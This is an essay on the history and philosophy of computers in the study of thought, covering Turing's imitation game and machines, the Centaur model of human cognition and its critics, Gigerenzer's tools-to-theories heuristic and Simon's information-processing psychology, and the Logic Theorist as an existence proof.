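# How computers change the idea of thinking, apart from imitating it

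## Turing's question and the usual way of modelling thought

Researchers who study the mind most often use computers to imitate it. They write a program, compare its behaviour with that of people, and take a close match as a sign that the program captures something of human thought. Researchers have also used computers in ways that don't require this likeness. A further claim is that people's idea of thinking changes as machines take over tasks that people once counted as thought.

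That claim starts from Alan Turing (1912–1954), a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast is about how people will speak, and it comes directly after his remark that the question "Can machines think?" is "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

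To answer whether machines can think, one has to say what "machine" and "think" mean, and the obvious method is to look at how people ordinarily use the words. Turing called this attitude dangerous. If ordinary use fixes the meaning, then a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll could settle the question, which he found absurd. He did not explain why, but the usage of the time suggests one reason. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes a definition from the Oxford dictionary of the day that contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". The same entry extended the word to a person who acts without intelligence, from habit or obedience to a rule. On that usage, a thinking machine is a contradiction in terms, whatever engineers build. One early critic, who had taken part in the 1949 Manchester seminars on mind and machine that led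 to Turing's paper, answered him by quoting this definition.

A 1950 poll on whether machines can think would have given the answer already implied by the dictionary definition of "think". Turing expected that answer to change as machines improved, and he wanted a question that could be investigated without waiting for the change.

### The imitation game

Turing replaces the question of whether machines can think with one about a game for three players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. A tries to mislead the interrogator and B tries to help, but it does B little good to insist that she is the woman, since A can type the same words. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took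 A's part.

The imitation game separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing saw no point in dressing a machine in artificial flesh, and no reason to penalise a machine for failing in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Written questions can cover almost any subject. In his specimen dialogue the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate after fifteen seconds, and takes about thirty to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but being slow and sometimes wrong at arithmetic helps a player pass for a person.

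Turing was loose about the rules. Gonçalves counts four pairings of A and B in the paper (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and concludes that Turing meant a thought experiment, which he varied to make a point, not a laboratory protocol. Turing did say that he was asking about "imaginable computers" rather than the ones then in working order. But he also believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The machine then running at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits. Gonçalves treats this forecast and the one about speech as a single prediction in two forms, with the error rate as a rough number for a culture in which people can talk of thinking machines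 without protest. Turing puts the two forecasts side by side but does not say that they are the same.

Turing proposed that success in the imitation game should count in a machine's favour. Failure would prove little because, as he acknowledged, a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does.

### The human computer and the universal machine

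The game does not test how a player arrives at its answers. Turing had studied this fourteen years earlier for one narrow kind of mental work, calculation by fixed rules. In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to do such work, like the calculators Gaspard de Prony organised in France in the 1790s. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) asked what processes such a person can carry out, and answered by breaking the work into its smallest parts.

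The person writes symbols on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book. The page's second dimension is only a convenience, so a tape of squares will do. The number of different symbols must be finite, because among infinitely many some would differ too slightly for anyone to tell them apart. In a footnote, Turing treats a symbol as the region of a unit square that the ink covers, and measures the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The restriction matters little, since people can string symbols together, as they do in numerals. But nobody can take in a long string at a glance, so one has to count the digits to tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999. Turing therefore puts a limit, B, on the number of squares that the person can observe at once.

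The person is also in some "state of mind", which represents whatever he or she is keeping track of, such as a one to carry. Turing assumes that the number of these states is also finite, for the same reason, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. The person's next step depends only on the observed symbols and the state of mind. In one simple operation, the person changes at most one symbol or shifts attention to a square within a fixed distance, and may enter a new state of mind.

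For example, a Turing machine can add one to a whole number by following three rules. It starts at the last digit, in a state called "carrying". If the digit is 9, it writes 0, moves one square to the left and stays in that state. If it is any other digit, it writes the next digit up and stops. If the square is blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules work for every whole number, however many digits it has.

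Because the symbols and the state of mind together determine each step, a machine can do the calculation. It needs one internal configuration for each state of mind and a table that gives the move for every combination of configuration and symbols. Turing gave another version of the argument for readers uneasy about finding states of mind in a machine. A person can always break off from a calculation and forget all about it, provided that he leaves a note explaining how to go on. If he does only one step at a sitting and then writes the next note, the note replaces his state of mind, and the notes and the tape together record the whole progress of the work.

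Turing admitted that such arguments are appeals to intuition and rather unsatisfactory mathematically. They also cover only one kind of thinking, calculation by rule. Within that limit, the machine is a model of a person, and Turing based its features on what a person with pencil and paper can and cannot do.

A table of rules is itself a finite string of symbols, so one can write it on a tape for another machine to read. This leads to the paper's most important result, quoted in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, that one can "invent a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". This universal machine reads the description of any other machine, looks up the rule that machine would apply, and carries it out, step after step. In 1950 Turing explained electronic computers in the same terms. The store corresponds to the human computer's paper and book of rules, the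 executive unit performs the individual operations, and the control takes the instructions in their proper order. An instruction might be the number 6809430217, in which 17 means "add" and the other digits name two places in the store.

Between the two papers, in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing described an experiment in which a person did the computer's work. Someone carried out a program, which he called a "paper machine", by hand. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) quote his set-up in *Turing's First Imitation Game*. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works the paper machine, and should be both a mathematician and a chess player to do it fast enough. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine, with the moves passed between two rooms, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing added that he had done a less ideal version of the experiment. In the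 same report, he called the idea of intelligence "emotional rather than mathematical".

Temtsin and Bartneck interpret the chess game as a test of how far people come to resemble machines. Weaker players rely more on searching through possible moves, while stronger players rely more on recognising familiar positions, so a poor player who concentrates on the board chooses moves more like the program does. This would explain why Turing asked for poor players, but he gave no reason, and he may equally have wanted an opponent that a program worked by hand could match.

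### Simulation and its test

The paper machine only had to play tolerable chess. A simulation in psychology has a stricter aim. It is a program meant to reproduce how people think, and researchers judge it by how well its behaviour matches people's, including their mistakes.

The most widely discussed current example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues described in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers that Meta had trained to predict the next word of a text. They then rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain-English transcripts. One gives the instruction to choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C, then lists each key press and the resulting points. The collection, Psych-101, holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The team left the original network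 unchanged and attached a small set of new adjustable numbers, 0.15 per cent as many, which they trained only on the participants' responses.

To test the result they held back a tenth of the participants. Before each choice the model gives a probability to every option, and the score depends on the probability that it gave to what the person in fact chose:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p_t(choice_t)

Here T is the number of choices and NLL is the negative log-likelihood, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and the specialist models that psychologists designed for particular tasks scored 0.56. In terms of probability, Centaur typically gave 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialist models. Centaur did better than the specialist models in all but one of the experiments where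 the team had such a model to compare. It also did well on tasks outside its training, including a game with three slot machines and a test of logical reasoning.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed, with a larger dataset of 208,021 participants, that Centaur predicts people better than its base model does on experiments it was not trained on. Ordinary commercial training, which aims to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers correctly rather than as people do, had the opposite effect. It made predictions of human choices worse in almost every comparison, and in the Qwen family of models the loss has grown with each generation.

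Critics have not disputed that Centaur predicts well, but they dispute what follows from it. One criticism is that predicting a person's next choice from all the earlier ones, as the test requires, is easier than producing a whole session unaided. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a game in which the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that merely expects people to repeat their last choice will be right on most trials, but if it plays by itself it may press the same key for ever. When they let Centaur play by itself, in some runs it never adapted to the switch. In the "horizon task", people explore more if they have more choices ahead of them. Centaur did not show this effect, which the task was designed to measure. On a card-sorting test outside its training, it made many more errors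 than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone on the horizon task, and reported that it earned about as many points as people (54.12 against 52.78) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams looked at different statistics, so both results can be true. The switching game is not a direct comparison with people, because its data came from a standard learning model. The other team's horizon result counts more against Centaur, because it uses human data and the task was in Centaur's training set.

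Another suspicion is that Centaur makes little use of information about the experiment and relies on patterns in the sequence of key presses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur fits best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks, and it beat them on two when given only the past key presses. It did best with the full text, so it was using some of the removed text.

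Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this further with fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. They kept the layout of each transcript and the record of past choices, but replaced the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance, so for these models, at least, past choices alone were not enough to predict behaviour. On familiar tasks, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion, but on unfamiliar tasks the larger models were clearly better.

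Human limits are harder for Centaur to reproduce. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reported the critics' complaint that the model recalls far too many digits and responds at superhuman speed.

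The deepest objection would remain even if all these faults were fixed. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of the mind has to rule things out. No serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to retrieve over time, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur would learn either pattern if the data contained it. In their view, it therefore models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories, but propose a more modest use for them, which is to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment anyone could predict, and so how much a real theory has left to explain.

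Binz and colleagues call Centaur a first step towards a theory, and their case study shows how they intend to use it. People chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Counting the favourable ratings and letting the best expert break ties seemed a promising rule, but it explained the choices much less well than Centaur did. The researchers looked at the cases that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and found that in all of them people had taken the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A rule that combined the number of favourable ratings with the experts' reliability then fitted the choices as well as the opaque Centaur did, and a reader can understand it.

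### Problem, procedure and material

Much of this dispute is easier to follow if we separate three questions about any thinking system: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what material carries out that procedure. The neuroscientist David Marr popularized a similar division in the early 1980s. One problem in Turing's sample dialogue, for example, is to add 34957 to 70764. A schoolchild adds the columns and carries, a patient person could count up from 34957, and someone with a large enough printed table could look up the answer. These are different procedures for the same problem, and a single procedure, such as column addition, can be carried out with pencil and paper, brass wheels or electronic circuits.

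Turing used the same separation to reject what he called a superstition, the importance people attached to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. The Analytical Engine, which the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, was to work entirely by wheels and cards, yet in principle it could do whatever an electronic computer does. Electricity therefore cannot matter to the theory. Turing advised anyone looking for real similarities to look for "mathematical analogies of function". His earlier paper machine used a person in place of wheels or circuits.

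Just as the same procedure can run on different materials, the same problem can be solved by different procedures. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses this point to criticise Centaur, arguing that two systems can perform the same cognitive function through entirely different mechanisms, so comparing only their outputs may give a system that thinks and one that does not the same rating. This is not a defect in the imitation game. Turing was even willing to admit a machine whose builders could not explain how it worked because they had used largely experimental methods, a description that fits Centaur fairly well.

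A simulation must meet a stricter standard, because it is a claim about procedure and behaviour is the only evidence for it. If people add in columns, they should be slower and make more mistakes on sums with many carries, whereas carries would make no difference if they looked the answers up. Errors and timing give evidence about how a system works that correct predictions of the next key press often don't. So although Centaur is still the better predictor of choices, its memory for digits and its reaction times are stronger evidence against it as an account of human thinking than its lead of 0.12 in average score is for it.

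Computers have contributed to the study of thinking in five other ways, which do not depend on programs resembling people. First, they have been a source of theories, since psychologists came to describe the mind in terms of the machines they used every day. Second, a working program can be an existence proof, showing that certain processes are enough for a task, whether or not people use them. Third, comparing people with machines that achieve the same ends by other means reveals features of human thought that would otherwise go unnoticed. Fourth, the failures of machines show how much people do by responding to circumstances rather than by following a plan. Fifth, computers become part of human thinking when people and their tools together work out what nobody works out alone.

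## How scientists' tools became theories of the mind

In the early 1950s few psychologists described thinking as computation, or hearing a faint tone as a statistical decision. Thirty years later both descriptions were common. In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer traced this change to the researchers' own tools rather than to new findings about people. He argued that psychologists had turned the methods they used every day to process their data into theories of how the mind works.

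He called this pattern the tools-to-theories heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often helps but is not guaranteed to work. In the first step, discovery, a tool that a scientist uses every day suggests a new way to think about what they study. In the second, acceptance, colleagues are more likely to take up the new idea if they use the same tool. The tool may be a physical instrument, such as a clock or a computer, or a method of analysis, such as a statistical test.

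Gigerenzer's tools-to-theories heuristic concerns the tools that scientists use in their research, so it is narrower than the familiar remark that every age compares the mind with its latest machine. The philosopher John Searle recalled hearing as a child that the brain was a telephone switchboard, but psychologists never did their research with switchboards. Gigerenzer suggested that psychologists' use of computers partly explains why computers caught on as an image of the mind and holograms did not. Even so, most research tools never become theories. Gigerenzer and Sturm, in *Psychology's Territories* (2007), give several examples, including the weights that early experimenters asked people to compare and the scanners that now produce images of the brain. The heuristic explains where some theories came from, but it can't predict which tools will yield one.

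### Perception as a statistical decision

Gigerenzer's main example is the significance test. A researcher who finds a difference between two groups calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large and, if it rarely would, concludes that the effect is real. John Arbuthnot used a kind of significance test in 1710 to try to prove the existence of God, and the modern techniques date from the 1920s, but experimental psychologists showed little interest in them before 1940. By the early 1950s, half the psychology departments in leading American universities taught the methods of the statistician R. A. Fisher. By 1955, roughly when Gigerenzer considers the tool to have become standard, more than 80 per cent of experimental articles in the leading journals used statistical inference to justify their conclusions.

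Fisher's rivals Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed a version of statistical testing in which the researcher chooses between two hypotheses. The researcher can make two kinds of mistake, accepting an effect that isn't there or missing one that is, and sets a cut-off in advance by weighing how serious each would be.

In 1954 the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed that people detect faint signals in the same way. Since the early nineteenth century, psychologists had explained detection by a threshold, so that a person heard a tone only if its effect on the nervous system exceeded a fixed amount. Signal detection theory has no fixed threshold. The nervous system is always active, so some excitation occurs at every moment, whether or not a tone sounds. The level of excitation varies along a bell curve, and a tone shifts the curve upwards, but the curves with and without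 a tone overlap. The listener chooses a cut-off and reports a tone whenever the level exceeds it.

An experimenter can then separate how well people hear from how readily they say "yes". A hit is a "yes" when there was a tone, and a false alarm is a "yes" when there was none. The listener's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the middles of the two curves:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

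The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about +1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. The formula can be derived by placing the middle of the no-tone curve at 0, the middle of the tone curve at d′ and the cut-off at k. The false-alarm rate is the share of the no-tone curve above k, so k = −z(false alarms). The hit rate is the share of the tone curve above k, so d′ − k = z(hits). Adding the two equations removes k and gives d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

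If one listener has 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. A second listener has 69 per cent hits and 7 per cent false alarms, so d′ is about 0.50 − (−1.48) = 1.98, also about 2. They hear equally well, but the second is more cautious. The first listener's cut-off lies halfway between the curves, and the second's lies half a standard deviation higher. If tones and silences are equally common, the higher cut-off would suit a person who thinks a false alarm is about two and a half times as bad as a miss. An experimenter who counted only the tones each listener reported would have concluded that the first heard better.

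This theory did not grow out of existing results. Tanner and Swets admitted that it appeared "inconsistent with the large quantity of existing data", and criticised the form of those data. As far as Gigerenzer could tell, experimenters had not commonly recorded both kinds of error before they learned statistics that distinguished them. Tanner later called his model a "Neyman-Pearson" detector, and his unpublished flow charts included a drawing of a little statistician working in the brain.

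If the tool mattered, people who had a similar idea before it became standard should have missed the idea's meaning or failed to persuade anyone. Gigerenzer knew of one case of each. In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of perceptual judgement that used the same two overlapping curves and was formally equivalent to signal detection theory. But neither he nor his followers described the perceiver as weighing the costs of errors and setting a cut-off. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik, at Berkeley, called the perceiver "an intuitive statistician", and his colleagues mostly rejected the idea. His statistician calculated correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together. Correlation was the favoured method of a rival camp in psychology, and the psychologist Ernest Hilgard dismissed it as "an instrument of the devil".

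Two cases that a historian picks out afterwards are weak evidence. Thurstone's is also weaker than it looks, because he could not have borrowed from Neyman and Pearson's first joint work on testing, which was published a year after his model. It is more telling that his followers did not take the step for another quarter of a century.

Psychologists who studied how people explain events also borrowed a theory from their tools. In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance, Fisher's technique for dividing the variation in a set of results among its possible sources. In his theory, to explain why Mary laughs at a comedian, we consider whether other people laugh at him and whether she laughs at every comedian. By 1967 about 70 per cent of experimental articles in psychology already used analysis of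 variance. Kelley's theory drew more than 900 references in a decade.

Kelley's theory reflects researchers' habits in using the technique as well as the technique's mathematics. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century trusted their theory and used similar tests to throw out suspect observations, whereas psychologists trusted their data and used the tests to reject hypotheses. Kelley's ordinary person also takes the data as given and tests explanations against them. Gigerenzer remarks that if Kelley had worked among those astronomers, he would have described a mind that starts from its expectations and checks the evidence against them.

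### From the machine to the mind

Turing asked whether a machine could have the abilities of a mind. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who had studied how managers make decisions, asked instead whether the mind works like a program. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, date this change to the summer of 1954, when Simon learned to program the IBM 701, the company's first computer to store programs in its own memory. Later that summer he began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. This led to information-processing psychology, which describes thinking as steps performed on symbols, as in a program.

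The kind of work Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell saw computers do mattered because most people knew them as calculating machines, and by the 1950s few psychologists regarded calculation as a model of intelligence. Newell had used an early machine at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, to print symbols that stood for aeroplanes on a radar screen, and he later said that he had never used a computer for numerical work.

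Some properties of computers then became part of theories of the mind. Simon and his colleagues wrote a program called EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer) to simulate how people learn and remember. The computers of the time were serial, meaning that they carried out one operation after another, and each operation took time. Simon later wrote that "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings", so he and his colleagues built EPAM to learn an amount roughly proportional to the time it had. This implies that people will take about twice as long to learn twice as many items, because each item needs its own steps and the steps can't overlap.

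Programmers' working habits also passed into psychology. Programmers learn to write a program in self-contained parts, called subroutines, and to hide the inner workings of each part from the rest. A computer runs a program equally well without this separation, but people find the program harder to read and correct. Willem Levelt's 1989 model of how people speak also divides the work among components that have no access to each other's inner workings. Gigerenzer and Sturm think a rule of good programming here became a claim about speech, and they note that critics attacked this part of the model.

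### The slow acceptance of information-processing psychology

In 1957 Simon forecast that within a decade psychologists would write most of their theories as computer programs or as statements about programs. That did not happen, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein use the second step of the heuristic to explain the delay. Most psychologists had no computer they could use, and those who had one often found it maddening.

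As late as 1969, the staff of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had used its computer to run experiments but had not simulated any mental process on it. The Center had seemed likely to be among the first to adopt the new psychology. Its co-founder George Miller championed it, and his 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, written with two colleagues, was so close to Newell and Simon's work that they accused Miller and his co-authors of taking their ideas. But the computer was hard to use. In an average week in 1965–66 it ran for 83 hours, with debugging and maintenance taking up 56 and leaving 27 for research. The subtitle of a 1966 technical report, *Programmanship*, was a joke about getting the better of a computer without tearing its wires out. Getting a program to work could take months.

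At Carnegie Mellon University, Simon and Newell had federal funds for computer simulation from about 1961, which were open to every cognitive psychologist in their department. Simon recalled that most of the younger staff were not convinced, "felt pushed", and stayed as close as they could to behaviourism, the older school that explained behaviour without referring to mental processes.

Attitudes changed as computers spread. In 1967, 15 per cent of cognitive research grants from America's National Institute of Mental Health included computer costs, and by 1975, 46 per cent did. Every Carnegie Mellon contributor to a 1973 symposium volume mentioned some kind of computer simulation. Simon estimated that the number of researchers in the field had "probably doubled or tripled" between about 1973 and 1979.

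These dates fit Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account only loosely, because it gives the decisive role to personal computers, which entered psychological laboratories in the late 1970s. By then, much of the growth that Simon described had already taken place, and access to shared machines must have caused a good part of it. The grant figures also don't show whether computers led researchers to the new theory or the reverse, since researchers who already liked the theory had a reason to ask for a computer.

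The Harvard figures show that psychologists found it hard to run simulations, not that they rejected the idea that thinking is information processing. Miller accepted the idea even though his Center ran no simulations. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam's comparison of mind and brain with software and hardware quickly became influential among philosophers, who do not use computers to collect data. Gigerenzer and Sturm cite Putnam's influence to show that the idea was available to psychologists who ignored it, but it also shows that a community can accept a theory without daily use of the tool behind it.

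### Simon's letters

Simon read Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account of his discovery before it was published, and commented on it in letters and emails between 1994 and 1996. He wrote "right on!" about its general thrust and found their reasons for the slow uptake convincing, but he made two objections.

Simon rejected Gigerenzer and Goldstein's subtitle, "Birth of a Metaphor". He wrote that a program that simulates human thought is a psychological theory in the same sense as the systems of differential equations that physicists use. Both describe how a system changes from one state to the next, so a researcher can derive predictions and compare them with what happens. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this a bold claim for almost anyone but Simon, and they went on using the word "metaphor". The two positions are compatible, because EPAM was a theory that experiments could contradict, and one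 of its main assumptions came from a machine.

Simon also thought this account gave the computer too much credit. He agreed that the computer was the crucial new thing, but argued that only people who had "already been wondering how to characterize humans as information processors" could have seen how to use it. He and Newell had come to it from studies of decision-making in organisations and at an air-defence station. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other founders of artificial intelligence, also had computers, but they organised their programs around formal logic, whereas Simon and Newell favoured trial and error guided by rules of thumb. Simon wrote "Down with first causes!", meaning that neither tools, nor data, nor theories always come first.

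Gigerenzer and Goldstein agreed, and replied that tools, data and theories develop together, more like a spiral than a straight line. This conceded little, because Gigerenzer had never offered the heuristic as the only route to a theory. But the comparison with McCarthy and Minsky does limit what the heuristic can explain. People with different interests drew different theories from similar machines, so the tool alone can't explain why Simon's theory described the mind as it did.

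Simon insisted that information-processing psychology extended earlier work, as relativity extended classical physics. He was thinking especially of the German psychologists Otto Selz and Karl Duncker. Duncker had asked people to think aloud as they solved problems, and Newell and Simon did the same. Gigerenzer and Goldstein accepted that the methods were similar, but still maintained that nobody in German or American psychology had previously described mental processes in terms of computer processes.

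### When the tool also supplies the evidence

A theory's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, but the philosopher David Papineau worried about how scientists come to accept one. If a change in laboratory routine can persuade them to believe a theory, he asked, how can they be tracking the truth? He suggested that familiarity with the tools might be only one necessary condition for acceptance, and that proper empirical support was another. Gigerenzer and Sturm thought this too simple, because some of the supporting evidence existed only because researchers had already adopted the theory. When a tool inspires a theory, the theory requires a certain kind of data, and researchers use the same tool to produce and analyse that data, the tool, theory and data appear to confirm one another.

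How serious this is depends on whether the new data could have contradicted the theory, and in signal detection they could. Suppose the old threshold theory is right, except that listeners who hear nothing sometimes guess "yes". A person with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms must hear 81 per cent of the tones, because 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.16 = 0.84. If the experimenter persuades them to guess less, so that false alarms fall to 7 per cent, hits should hardly change, because 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.07 = 0.82. Signal detection theory predicts hits will fall to about 70 per cent. Psychologists learned from the statistical tool to record false alarms, but those records can still refute the theory that the tool inspired.

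After Kelley, research on causal explanation gave people less chance to contradict his theory. Analysis of variance needs repeated observations, so experimenters told participants how often events occurred. Earlier, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte had shown people moving dots and found that they directly saw one dot launch or chase another, without apparent inference. A participant who reads how many people laughed at a comedian cannot perceive a cause in this way. Experiments that supply frequencies can show how well people use them, but not that people often find causes without them.

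A tool can also fix what researchers count as an error. In a well-known problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city 85 per cent of cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the cab was Blue. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that it was Blue as

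(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.41

The median answer was 0.80, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people neglect each company's share of the cabs. Gigerenzer objected that statisticians could defend other answers, including 0.80 if they start by assuming that either company was equally likely to be responsible. He thought psychologists had learned statistics from textbooks that presented it as a single method with one correct result, and had carried that assumption into their studies of reasoning.

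The cab problem does not fully support Gigerenzer. Treating the companies as equally likely ignores the 85 and 15 per cent in the question, which is reasonable only if a company's share of the cabs is a poor guide to its share of the accidents. His experiments on confidence are stronger evidence. People who said they were 100 per cent certain of their answers to general-knowledge questions were right only about 80 per cent of the time, which psychologists called overconfidence. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked people after each set of questions how many they thought they had got right, the overestimate disappeared for 80 to 90 per cent of them. The participants evidently distinguished the probability that a single answer was right from the frequency of right answers, which researchers had treated as the same quantity.

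One way to escape the circle is to claim less about how people think. In *How to Explain Behavior?* (2020), Gigerenzer describes "as-if" theories, which use statistics or the mathematics of rational choice to work out the best solution to a problem, without claiming that people reach it by those steps. Gigerenzer and Sturm warn that such a model may merely redescribe behaviour. They recommend looking for several independent sources of support, as chemists and physicists eventually found for atoms.

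### Neural networks and language models

Simon remarked in one of his emails that the connectionists owed much of their popularity to the portability of their programs. Connectionists model the mind with neural networks, which consist of many simple units whose connections change with training. The 1993 article *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* distinguished two ways of using these networks. A researcher can build a network to carry out an existing theory, in which case it works as a kind of statistical tool for analysing complicated data, or can build theories on general principles taken from networks. Gigerenzer used the word "discovery" for the move from the first use to the second.

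Unlike the designers of the IBM 701, the designers of neural networks borrowed from the study of mind and brain from the start. University of Michigan's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* includes a researcher's remark that many core ideas behind today's systems came out of cognitive science. It also describes studies that use the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, to investigate the short-term memory people need for reading. A reader has to remember the subject of a sentence until the verb arrives, and eye tracking records where the eyes linger. If these studies lead to the claim that readers retrieve earlier words as a transformer does, a feature of the machine will have become a hypothesis about people, as seriality did in EPAM. But the test will be less circular, because the reading times come from people rather than from the network.

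Programming still gives psychologists ideas more directly, too. Programmers call a small language designed for one kind of task a domain-specific language, and *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) applies that idea to how people understand one another's minds.

Researchers disagree about whether language models should also become theories of the mind. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call them arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available, and argue that those who dismiss them as "just next-token predictors" need to justify that view better. Resnik, in *Are language models models?* (2026), wants them to remain tools. He tests the claim that they model human language at each of Marr's three levels, and finds it clearly false for the physical implementation, poorly motivated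 for the procedure and problematic even for the problem being solved. Mueller and Palmer, in *Blueprints of the Mind*, attribute the loose use of "tool", "model" and "theory" to cognitive scientists' lasting hope that their computational frameworks will describe the mind and not only the data.

Prediction alone can't decide between these positions because, as with Centaur, different procedures can give the same answers. Gigerenzer's account adds a reason to look at how researchers prepared the data. To train Centaur, Binz and colleagues had to turn every experiment into text, just as Kelley's followers had to turn causes into frequencies. Text works well for a choice between slot machines, but not for the problem Tanner and Swets set out to explain, in which a light is so faint that people are unsure whether they saw it. A transcript can only record that the light appeared. A language model's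 success on such a collection is therefore stronger evidence about the kinds of thinking that researchers can write down than about other kinds.

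## What a working program can prove without copying a person

A program can settle some questions about thinking even if nobody believes that people work the way it does. Suppose someone claims that nothing can do a certain task without some ingredient X, which might be insight, consciousness or a grammar present from birth. A program that does the task without X refutes the claim. Researchers call such a program an existence proof, and the reasoning behind it is short:

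- Claim: every system that does task T has X.
- Observation: this program does T and lacks X.
- Conclusion: the claim is false.

A single program that does a task without some feature X disproves the claim that every system needs X to do it. Most disputes about such existence proofs are therefore about whether the program really does the task and whether it really lacks X. The program also shows that the processes it uses are enough for the task. It leaves open how people do the task, just as aeroplanes show that flying does not require flapping even though birds fly that way.

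### The Logic Theorist

The best-known early example is the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw and described in a RAND report of June 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. These theorems concern "not p", written ¬p, "p or q", written p ∨ q, and "if p then q", written p → q. *Principia* defines p → q as ¬p ∨ q.

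The program started with a handful of axioms and could also use earlier theorems from the book. It had three main ways to derive new formulas from known ones. Substitution replaces a letter with a formula wherever the letter occurs. Detachment takes A and A → B and gives B. Chaining takes A → B and B → C and gives A → C, so p → (p ∨ p) and (p ∨ p) → p together give p → p.

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the formula it had to prove, whereas a textbook proof runs forwards from the axioms. To prove B by detachment, it looked for a known theorem of the form A → B and then tried to prove A. To prove A → C by chaining, it looked for a known A → B and tried to prove B → C, or looked for a known B → C and tried to prove A → B.

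The theorem ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, for example, means that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. No earlier theorem turns into it by substitution alone, but detachment can use the known theorem (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A). If A is p and B is p ∨ q, the right-hand side is the formula to prove, and the left-hand side, p → (p ∨ q), becomes the new problem. That formula follows by substitution from another known theorem, A → (A ∨ B). These steps in reverse order give the proof.

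The search can also go wrong because the axiom (A ∨ A) → A fits every problem. A can stand for the whole formula, but the new problem is then longer than the old one. The program therefore used similarity tests to skip theorems too unlike the formula it was trying to prove.

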